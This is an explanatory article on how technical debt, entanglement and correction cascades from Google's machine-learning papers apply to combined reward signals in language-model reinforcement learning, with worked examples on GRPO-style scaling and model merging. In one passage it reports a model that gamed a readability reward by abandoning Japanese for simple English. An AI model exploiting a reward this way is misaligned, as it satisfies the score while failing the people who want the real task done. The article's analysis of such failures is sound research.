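# Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in machine learning technical debt, applied to the rewards that train language models

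## What technical debt means and how a training reward is put together

Technical debt is the future maintenance work that developers take on by building something quickly now. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, writing about ordinary business software. In 2014 and 2015, engineers at Google applied it to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. They argued that machine learning systems accumulate technical debt especially easily because their parts depend on one another in ways that no programmer wrote down.

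The same reasoning may apply to how AI companies train language models. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, a company trains it further by scoring its answers with several reward signals, such as tests that code must pass, predictions of what people would prefer, and penalties for rambling. Different people can own different signals, and each may understand their own signal well but fail to foresee what the model will learn from all the signals together. It is an open question whether the Google engineers' account explains that failure or something simpler does.

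### Debt and modular design

The metaphor of technical debt comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program that a small team at Wyatt Software built for managers of short-term securities. New types of security kept appearing, so the team began with a working prototype and extended it bit by bit. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest, which can grow until a whole engineering organisation comes to a stop. The term stuck, although the likeness to a loan is loose. *Technical Debt*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that shortcuts in code can stop saving time within weeks.

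Wyatt could keep repaying its technical debt because its program was built from separate parts. The team worked in Smalltalk, an object-oriented language, in which each object bundles some data with the operations allowed on it and prevents the rest of the program from accessing that data directly. Cunningham credited this modularity with letting the team make "massive revisions" when the market moved. Modular design depends on interfaces, which specify what each part accepts and returns. For example, if a function's interface specifies that it returns a list of bond prices in ascending order, a programmer can replace its slow sorting method with a fast one, test the function alone and release it without reading the code that calls it. The callers get the same results as before, as long as the new version still meets the specification.

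Every engineer on Cunningham's team kept a general knowledge of the whole program, about four megabytes of source code, and he warned that too much immature code leads to "extreme specialization of programmers". The team could clear its technical debt because the program had separable parts and the team was small enough for everyone to know all of them. The Google papers concern systems whose parts can no longer be separated.

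### What the Google engineers claimed

Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) brought the metaphor to a workshop at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, in *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. D. Sculley, the lead author, was then a Google engineer working on machine learning, data mining and information retrieval, according to the Software Engineering Daily podcast episode *Machine Learning and Technical Debt with D. Sculley Holiday Repeat* (2015). A year later, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) made the case at the main conference in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. The ten authors, all at Google, included all six from the workshop paper.

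"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" names no products, but its examples and references point to advertising. It mentions choosing whether to show an ad and cites earlier work on detecting malicious ads, and seven of its ten authors had co-written a 2013 paper on predicting which ads people click. Such systems run continuously and may retrain on fresh data, and a mature one may run dozens or hundreds of models at once.

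Sculley and colleagues' central claim is that data erodes the boundaries on which modular design depends. They start from the premise that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic. For example, nobody can write down a rule for which ads a given person will click. Without a specification of what a part should do, nobody can write a guarantee that lets other people rely on it without examining how it works. The part's behaviour depends on the data it received, some of which comes from other parts.

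In one of their examples, a model takes as input a signal that another team produces, and the signal is miscalibrated, say consistently too high. The model has probably learned to fit the error. If the other team corrects the signal without notice, that team's work improves, but the model may get worse. The bond-sorting function carries no such risk, because its callers rely on its specified behavior and have no reason to adapt to its quirks. Its callers are also easier to find, because compilers and linkers can trace which code calls which, whereas tools that trace which models consume which data were far less common in 2015.

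The engineers named several mechanisms of technical debt. Entanglement means that the effect of one part depends on the others, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. In a correction cascade, each part corrects the output of the one before. Undeclared consumers are systems that use another system's output without its producer knowing. Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it later trains on, or when two systems influence each other through the world.

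All of this is testimony from experienced engineers. The 2015 paper contains no experiment, survey or count of incidents. Its one guess at proportions is that a mature system "might" end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. It also cites one loss, the $465 million that Knight Capital's trading system lost in 45 minutes, but that happened at another company, and Sculley and colleagues say only that obsolete experimental code was "apparently" the cause.

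The abstract of "Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt" (2014) calls it "remarkably easy" to incur massive maintenance costs with machine learning. The abstract of "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) makes the stronger claim that this is "common", but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens. The 2015 paper acknowledges that technical debt provides no strict metric for a team to track over time, and offers questions instead, such as "Does improving one model or signal degrade others?" A team could test this by experiment on a set of training rewards. Both papers are useful for describing mechanisms that can be checked by reasoning and testing, but they are very weak evidence of how often those mechanisms do damage.

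### What later studies counted

Other researchers have since tried to measure technical debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to it, such as "TODO: fix this properly". This self-admitted technical debt is the easiest kind to find. In 2023, Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 others and found twice the density of such comments in the machine learning code. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, extended the comparison to software built around large language models, with 159 projects of each type. Their detector flagged 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects and 4.10% in the other machine learning projects.

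They checked 377 flagged comments by hand and found that 166 (44%) were false alarms, so the true levels are probably a good deal lower. The near-tie between the two kinds of project holds only if the detector errs about equally often in both. Even a better detector would find only the shortcuts that programmers knew about and confessed. The debts that most concerned the Google engineers are hidden ones that arise between parts of a system, where programmers may not notice them.

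Surveys of practitioners run into the same difficulty. Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024), in *Technical debt in AI-enabled systems*, surveyed 53 practitioners about nine kinds of debt, which did not include entanglement, and showed each person short scenarios of six. Of the 37 who considered undeclared consumers, 29 had rarely or never met the problem, yet 30 rated it highly severe. The low frequency is hard to interpret because producers, by definition, do not know about their undeclared consumers. In addition, 24 of the 53 respondents worked in companies with fewer than ten employees, where few people could use an output without its producer knowing.

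For *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with nine practitioners to review a list of candidate problems. The researchers built the list by taking standard activities, such as handling missing values or choosing an evaluation metric, and asking whether each might be missing, insufficient or wrong. The practitioners kept 30 of the 34 candidates and considered 24 highly relevant, 14 of them in data preparation. Because the list treats each activity separately, it leaves out problems that arise when two sound activities affect each other, and such problems could not easily have surfaced in the focus groups.

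The broadest tally, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, July 2026), sorts the debt found in a review of 60 research papers into 31 types. Data debt, meaning problems such as poor or unstable data, is the most common, appearing in 27 papers (45%). Hidden feedback loops appear in nine papers (15%), undeclared consumers in six (10%), and correction cascades and entanglement in four each (6.67%).

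That last figure is the share of papers in the review that discuss entanglement, not the share of practitioners who have run into it. One of the four is the 2015 Google paper, which leaves three others in about a decade of literature. The labels have also changed meaning. Tukur and colleagues use "correction cascade" for any fix that introduces new defects elsewhere, whereas the Google engineers meant one model trained on top of another to correct it. The tally therefore shows how little researchers have written about entanglement, which could be rare or could be common and hard to see.

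One of the review's remedies for technical debt is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores that stand in for people's judgments. This method has many parts of its own that someone has to maintain.

### One step of training on rewards

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or earlier models, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

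A step begins with a prompt, such as a request to write a short program that finds the median of a list and to explain how it works. The policy then generates several rollouts. A rollout is one complete answer or, when the model works as an agent, one full sequence of actions such as opening files and running commands. The rollouts differ because the policy picks its words partly at random.

Next, each reward component scores each rollout. A reward component is one source of score, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code gives the right output) or a penalty for length. The training program combines the scores into a single number, most simply by a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a rollout y, with K components,

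R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

where each r is a component's score and each w is the weight on it. The invented example below has four rollouts and three components. The weights are 1.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for the score from a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people or other judges prefer), and 0.1 for length, which counts as minus one for every hundred words.

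| Rollout | Tests passed | Reward model | Length | Total | Total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | −6 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The last column drives the update. In methods that compare rollouts within a group, the training program subtracts the group's average, here 0.5, from each total. The result is the rollout's advantage, A(y). The program then changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

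Σ A(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over the rollouts, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout y, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes the parameters towards making the rollout more likely, and a negative one pushes them away. Many versions also divide the advantages by their spread and limit how far one step can move the policy. The program averages over many prompts at once, generates fresh rollouts from the changed policy, and repeats the step, often thousands of times.

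The policy's parameters respond only to each rollout's total reward. Rollout C ties with B for the best score from the reward model, but the update still makes C less likely because C failed the tests. Someone who maintains the reward model can inspect its scores one by one and find them all sensible, but none of those scores affects the policy by itself.

Real training runs draw on more kinds of component than these three. The usual ones are:

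- checks with a definite answer, such as unit tests, a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or a proof checker;
- reward models;
- graders, which are language models that read a rollout against written criteria and return a score;
- rules of form, including length penalties, required formats and a bonus for answering in the user's language;
- signals about conduct, such as a classifier that flags dangerous content or a penalty for tampering with the tests;
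- a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, which some teams add to the reward and others build into the update.

Besides adding scores, the combining code may set the total to zero when an answer breaks the format, cap a score that would otherwise dominate, put scores on a common scale, or apply some components only to some prompts. The components, their weights and this code together make up the reward stack. Like the systems in the Google papers, it feeds several signals, possibly from several teams, into one learning process.

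### Matching the two vocabularies

Most of the 2015 terms have a natural counterpart in the reward stack.

| In the 2015 paper | In reward-based training |
|---|---|
| Input signal | Reward component |
| Model that learns from the signals | Policy |
| Prediction | Rollout, or the score that a component gives it |
| Weight on an input, which training sets | Weight on a component, which people set |
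| Correction model | Component added to offset a fault in what another one rewards |
| Consumer of predictions | Any process that reuses rollouts or scores, such as one that selects data for SFT |
| Training data that the model has influenced | Rollouts from the current policy, and later data derived from them |
| Configuration | Weights, thresholds and combining code |

The main mismatch is in the row on weights. In an ad-click predictor, training decides how much each input counts. If a signal turns noisy, retraining on fresh clicks will tend to lower its weight, which partly corrects the problem. In a reward stack, people choose the weights and the policy adapts to them. If a component goes wrong, its weight stays the same, and the policy moves towards whatever the faulty component now rewards. The policy also adapts to deliberate changes, and the weights still stay fixed. Suppose the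 person responsible for length halves the length weight in the example above, from 0.1 to 0.05. Rollout B now totals 1.1 and rollout A 1.0, so the update most strongly reinforces B, the answer that is three times as long. Over many steps the policy's answers will tend to lengthen, and nothing in the loop will revise the 0.05. A team can automate the search for good weights, but someone still has to decide what the search should aim for.

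The systems differ in their targets as well as their weights. An ad-click predictor is trained to predict clicks, which don't depend on the quality of its inputs, so a broken input shows up as worse predictions. The policy is trained to maximize the total score, which the components themselves define. A broken component can therefore leave the score unchanged or even raise it, and training will seem to be going well to people watching that score. The 2015 description still applies inside a reward model, where training does set the weights and people's recorded preferences provide a target to check against.

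## Entanglement: why the effect of one reward depends on the others

To explain entanglement, Sculley and colleagues' 2015 paper considers a model with input features x₁, …, xₙ, each a measured quantity such as the hour at which a person sees an ad. If the distribution of values in x₁ changes, the importance, weights or use of the other n − 1 features may all change when the model retrains. Adding a feature xₙ₊₁ or removing any feature xⱼ can have similar effects. "No inputs are ever really independent," they write. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust.

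The CACE principle holds for input features because training sets all the weights together. If two features carry overlapping information, the weight of each depends on what the other supplies. In a reward stack, people set the weights, so doubling w₃ in R = Σ w_k r_k leaves w₁ and w₂ unchanged. If the principle holds for rewards, it must hold for other reasons, and a standard mathematical result suggests that it may not hold at all.

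### An ideal case in which the effects add up

The mathematics applies to training with a drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually its own starting point. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus the penalty:

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

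The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The constant β sets how heavily the reward is reduced for this divergence.

A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best possible policy for a single prompt. It treats the probability of every answer as a number that can be chosen freely, as long as the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

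R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for π gives the ideal policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The factor of proportionality is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one compares two answers a and b:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + Σ w_k (r_k(a) − r_k(b))/β

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. Each reward component adds its own term to the log-odds, and no component appears in another's term.

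In the median-program example, rollouts A and B both pass the tests, but the reward model scores B higher and A is shorter. With β = 0.1, the tests add 0 to the log-odds of A against B, the reward model adds −3 and the length penalty adds +4, for a total of +1. If the owner of the length penalty halves its weight, that term falls to +2 and the total to −1, so B becomes more likely than A, assuming the reference model gave both the same probability. The log-odds change by −2 whatever the reward model's scores are, so the owner could calculate this change without knowing that the reward model existed.

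Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned this result into a method. They trained one policy per reward. To choose each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, they raised each policy's token probabilities to the power of its reward's weight and multiplied the results together. In the ideal case, this reproduces the policy that training on the weighted sum would have given. They tried it with LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on summaries scored for quality and faithfulness, using eleven weightings. The combined policies generally achieved better trade-offs than policies trained on both rewards at once, but for a chat assistant, joint training was better at balancing harmlessness against humour. An exact match was unlikely because the formula applies to whole answers and the method works token by token, but the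 separately trained effects came close to adding up.

The result depends on the penalty. Without one, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and nothing adds up any more. Shi and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

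A policy trained on reward 1 alone always gives answer 1, and one trained on reward 2 alone always gives answer 2. A policy trained on both always gives answer 4, which neither single-reward run ever produced. Swapping the scores of answers 3 and 4 would leave both single-reward policies unchanged but switch the joint policy to answer 3. Two people who each studied only a run on their own reward could not predict which answer training on both would produce.

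A very small penalty may not help much either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a real model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, because that is easier to learn than the spread-out ideal policy. Even with a substantial penalty, the separation fails for four reasons: how often a behaviour occurs is a curved function of its log-odds, training programs rescale scores within a group of rollouts, reward components correlate with one another, and all behaviours share the same parameters.

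### Log-odds and frequencies

People who look after a reward component usually track frequencies, such as the share of answers that pass the tests or contain an apology. A frequency p depends on the log-odds z through

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose a component adds 2 to the log-odds of some behaviour that starts at −4. The behaviour's frequency rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, or about ten percentage points. If another component has already added 2, the same component instead raises the frequency from 11.9% to 50%, or 38 points. For a behaviour that starts at +4, it adds less than two points.

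This curve is a fairly harmless form of entanglement by itself, since a team can correct for it by recording log-odds. It causes more trouble when a behaviour is so rare that training hardly ever samples it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. The two models differ in other ways, but their starting rates explain much of the gap. A group of eight rollouts would contain at least one success about 25% of the time at the higher rate and 4% at the lower. When no rollout succeeds, all get the same score and the policy learns nothing from that component. A component that has almost no effect while a behaviour is rare can therefore have a large one once another component has made the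 behaviour several times more common.

### Rescaling scores within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms for training language models on rewards. It computes advantages as in the median example, then divides them by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. This division keeps the size of the updates steady, but it also makes the effect of each reward component depend on the others.

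A pass-or-fail correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts pass. If it has a weight of 1 and is the only reward, GRPO multiplies it by 1/0.5 = 2, so a correct rollout's advantage is 2 higher than an incorrect one's. Suppose someone then adds a second component that is independent of correctness and has a standard deviation of 1.0. Because the variances of independent components add, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.118, and the multiplier on correctness falls to 1/1.118 ≈ 0.89. Being correct now raises a rollout's advantage by less than half as much as before, although nobody changed the correctness reward or its weight. Raising that weight can't fully undo the change, because the multiplier only approaches 2 as the weight goes to infinity.

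For any one prompt, GRPO divides every component by the same number, which changes the size of the step but not the components' relative weights. But the new component may vary a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, in which case correctness loses most of its influence on the former and keeps it on the latter. When a team builds the drift penalty into the update, the balance between the rewards and the penalty also shifts, because GRPO doesn't divide the penalty there.

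Correlation makes the divisor harder to predict. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of the total is the sum of all the covariances between components, including each component's covariance with itself. In their example with three rewards, the one with the widest spread accounts for 91.1% of this sum and so largely determines how strongly all three count. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), negative correlation can shrink the divisor towards zero, which amplifies noise. For instance, two rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.98 nearly cancel, leaving a total with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies differences between rollouts by 10, so small accidental differences produce large updates.

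Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved what this implies for each component's influence. For large groups, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σ σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. In the example above, the correlation between correctness and the advantage drops from 1 to 0.45, while the new component's is 0.89. The policy mostly learns whatever varies most, regardless of what anyone considers important.

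They also showed this in practice by training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward scored accuracy and the other scored readability. In the training run where they plotted both, readability varied more throughout. A version of Llama with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simple English sentence, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. On the test set, its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate language model acting as a judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of cases. Both rewards were reasonable measures for Japanese text, but the readability score was not meant to check that the text was Japanese.

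### Rescaling each reward separately

One remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's average, divides by its standard deviation, and sums the results. With this change, the Llama model kept writing Japanese, its accuracy score ended at 0.66, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same thing in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, but add a step that rescales the sum across the whole batch of prompts. They were concerned that GRPO loses information. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns both, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the better rollout earns only one reward. GDPO scales each reward separately, which gives ±1.41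 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second, before the batch step.

The table below compares how much entanglement these methods remove. It gives the multiplier on the correctness reward from the earlier example under each method, assuming that all prompts behave alike.

| Component added to correctness | GRPO | GDPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation 1, independent | 0.89 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
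| Standard deviation 10, independent | 0.10 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation +0.5 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation −0.5 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under GDPO, a new component's scale no longer matters, which removes the worst failures, such as a component with a standard deviation of 10 that nearly erases correctness. The number of components and their correlations still matter because of the batch step. MO-GRPO leaves the multiplier unchanged, but its total grows with the number of components, so correctness still makes up a smaller share of what the policy learns from.

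The results favour separate scaling, but not by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using one reward for correctness and one for format, and averaged the results of five runs. On a standard test, the model got 32.8% of answers right with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model learned to make correct calls but got the format right 0% of the time. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to be correct and brief scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

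Hu and colleagues independently compared the two methods on code generation with seven reward components. Averaged over four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. Their own method, which keeps the summed reward but divides by a figure based on correlations instead of covariances, scored higher than both at every model size. In each of these papers, the researchers' own method scored best, so the ranking is less certain than the general point that the choice of scaling changes what a model learns from the same rewards and weights.

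Separate scaling also leaves the weights hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a correctness weight of 1 and a length reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, because brevity was much easier to learn than mathematics. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. When they counted the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With this conditional reward at full weight, GDPO's accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Someone in charge of the length weight would have needed to know how the length reward depended on correctness to predict the effect of changing it.

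### Components that rise and fall together

Making one reward conditional on another creates a new dependence, because the two then tend to rise and fall together. The effect is easiest to see with every reward on a common scale, where each has a standard deviation of 1. To a first approximation, a small training step raises a component's average score in proportion to its covariance with the total, which is

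w_k + Σ w_j ρ_jk

where the sum runs over the other components and ρ_jk is the correlation between components j and k. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1.0, format has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. The push on format is then 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, of which 0.8 comes from the correctness reward. If the person responsible for format removed the format reward entirely, format would still improve at first, at nearly three quarters of the previous rate. It would be easy to conclude from the full run that a weight of 0.3 was working well.

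Correlation also complicates the ideal case, where contributions to the log-odds of single answers add up exactly. People mostly care about behaviours, such as flattering the user, and each behaviour covers many possible answers. Suppose a behaviour covers just two answers, equally likely at the start. One component multiplies the odds of one answer by 9 and doesn't change the other's, which multiplies the odds of the behaviour by (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A second component, tested by itself, also multiplies them by 5. If the effects were separate, the two components together would multiply the odds by 25. But the factor is (81 + 1)/2 = 41 if both raise the odds of the same answer, and (9 + 9)/2 = 9 if they raise the odds of different answers. The prediction of 25 is right only if the two components' effects are uncorrelated across the answers that make up the behaviour, and neither component's owner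 can tell whether they are from that component alone.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured how much correlated rewards overlap in a small model learning to call tools. Following Liu and colleagues' design, they set the rewards for format, length and structure to zero unless the answer was at least partly accurate. Pairs of rewards varying together, rather than rewards varying individually, accounted for 34% of the variation in the combined signal with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

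With this much overlap, it isn't clear what a weight means. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings. A weight of 0.3 on length could apply to the raw length score, in which case correlations need no correction. It could apply only to the part of the length score that varies independently of the other rewards. Or it could specify how strongly the combined signal should track length. The three readings lead to different training signals, and two people on the same team could easily hold different ones without noticing.

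They tried to enforce the second reading by removing the correlations before adding the rewards. In a mathematics task where the correctness and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, this turned weights of 1.0 and 0.3 into effective weights of 2.94 and −2.01. The negative weight taught the policy to avoid the required format, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. On tool calling with three rewards, their method achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, but slightly lower accuracy on new problems. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, also blames correlated components for four failed attempts at per-reward scaling in a search agent.

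Rewards can also conflict. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes training an image generator with two rewards, one for following the request faithfully and one for looking appealing. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both scores. Part of the second reward's effect was therefore to cancel a side effect of the first.

### One set of parameters

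The derivation of the ideal policy treated each answer's probability as freely adjustable. A language model has no separate dial for each answer. It computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters θ, so when training makes rollout y to prompt x more likely, the probability of an unrelated answer y′ to another prompt x′ usually changes as well. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

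Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η A(y) · ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩

where A(y) is the rollout's advantage and the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the inner product is zero and the update has no side effect on y′. Otherwise a reward that never scores y′ still changes how often the model produces it.

One way to measure how large these side effects are in practice is to train a separate model on each reward and then merge the models. This resembles a remedy that Sculley and colleagues proposed for entanglement, which was to isolate models and combine their predictions. They warned that the combination can itself become entangled. If the models' errors start out uncorrelated, improving one model can make the combination less accurate when its remaining errors overlap more with those of the others.

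In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tested a form of merging that needs little computation. They started from one copy of LLaMA-7B, trained it separately on each of two rewards, and took weighted averages of the resulting parameters. The merged models came close to those trained on both rewards at once, whereas the averages should have produced poor text if the rewards' effects on the parameters were badly entangled. For news summaries scored on completeness and factuality, the gap between the merged models and an ideal point was 0.367, compared with 0.340 for joint training. For summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 against 1.186, a slight advantage for merging. Averaging four models trained on four different rewards for a chat assistant also worked.

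This is the best evidence that separately trained rewards can combine almost linearly in a real model, but the models must share a pretrained starting point and stay fairly close to it, since a neural network behaves roughly linearly only over small changes. Some of the rewards were also very similar. Outside the summarisation tests, most of the text experiments used reward models that all scored whether an answer was adequate, which left little room for conflict between them.

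Later work found cases where the approximation fails. When Shi and colleagues combined three single-reward assistants with equal weights, adding up their predictions earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. They also proved that under the usual drift penalty, averaging parameters cannot always produce the best policy for a mix of rewards, whatever the weights. *Bone Soups* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends training each model on a different mixture of the rewards, rather than on a single reward, before merging them. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) cautions that if the single-reward models differ too much, the merged model can do badly on every reward.

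Three papers from the summer of 2026 extend the question to models trained by reinforcement learning on different tasks, and their results conflict. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the parameter changes of these specialists are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere very little. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning merge better than models trained by other methods, across all the merging techniques and base models tested. But in *Sparsity Curse* (2026), every technique tried on a pair of reinforcement-learning models lowered performance, while the same techniques improved a pair of models trained by supervised fine-tuning, though the supervised models started from a lower level and had more room to improve. Specialists in different tasks are an easy test for interference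 between rewards, because a coding reward and a tool-use reward mostly score different answers, whereas the components of a reward stack often score the same answer.

Averaging also covers only part of what teams do. A merged model applies each reward's changes at partial strength, but a team that adds a new reward normally keeps the old ones at full weight. Under the penalised objective, the full sum of two rewards has the same ideal policy as their average with β cut in half, so the policy moves further from the reference model. The theoretical case for linear combination depends on staying close to the starting point, so it weakens with each reward that a team adds at full weight.

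## Corrections stacked on corrections

Teams often add a reward component because an existing one has produced unwanted behaviour. Sculley and colleagues describe the same habit in prediction systems, where it creates a chain of models that they call a correction cascade. An engineer who has a model for problem A and needs one for a slightly different problem A′ trains a small second model that takes the first model's output and corrects it. Someone may later train a third model on top of the second, and so on.

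Each model in the chain depends on the errors of the one before. The chain can therefore reach what *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single part more accurate makes the whole system worse. The same thing happens in the paper's example of the miscalibrated signal, where a model that has learned to subtract an error keeps subtracting it after the error is gone.

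In a prediction system, retraining the downstream model on the corrected signal may repair the damage, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that it sometimes doesn't. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as one that lowers a model's own error but raises the error of a downstream model, even after the downstream model is retrained. This can happen, for example, when the downstream model relied on two inputs whose errors offset each other, or when the better input calls for a more complex rule than the downstream model can represent, or for more training examples than it has. The paper also demonstrates the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

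A reward stack has even less protection, because its weights stay fixed when the policy retrains.

### A penalty that outlives its purpose

Suppose a reward model overvalues length by 0.5 points per 100 words. The policy's answers grow longer, so a second team adds a length penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words, which exactly cancels the bias. Later the first team retrains the reward model on better data and removes the bias. The table shows two answers to the same question at each stage. The brief answer has 200 words and a true quality of 1.0, and the thorough answer has 600 words and a true quality of 2.0.

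| Reward stack | Brief answer | Thorough answer | Thorough minus brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reward model | 2.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| Biased reward model with penalty | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Corrected reward model with penalty | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrected reward model alone | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

The first team's improvement makes the stack score the worse answer higher. Every answer now loses an unwarranted half point per 100 words. In the ideal case from the previous section, with β = 0.5, the change divides the odds of the thorough answer against the brief one by about 55.

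Both teams' checks would look fine, because the reward model agrees better with people's judgments than before and the answers are getting shorter, which is the purpose of the penalty. The second team can't safely make its change first either, because dropping the penalty while the bias remains brings back the gap of +3.0, so the stack stays correct only if both teams make their changes together.

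This deadlock doesn't require any of the complications that make rewards entangled, because the scores are only added together. If the reward model's bias is b per 100 words and the penalty is p, each extra 100 words changes the total reward by b − p. The best value of p is b, so the penalty's owner has to track the bias of another team's model. In practice, b probably varies between kinds of question. If it were 0.8 for open-ended requests and 0.2 for factual ones, a flat penalty of 0.5 would be right on average, but too small for the first and too large for the second.

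Sculley and colleagues suggest either giving the original model inputs that distinguish the cases, so that it can learn the correction itself, or training a separate model for the new problem. For signals that change without notice, they suggest using a frozen copy until someone has vetted the new version. Freezing the biased reward model would have kept the penalty accurate, but the team would have continued training with an outdated model.

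### Length penalties in practice

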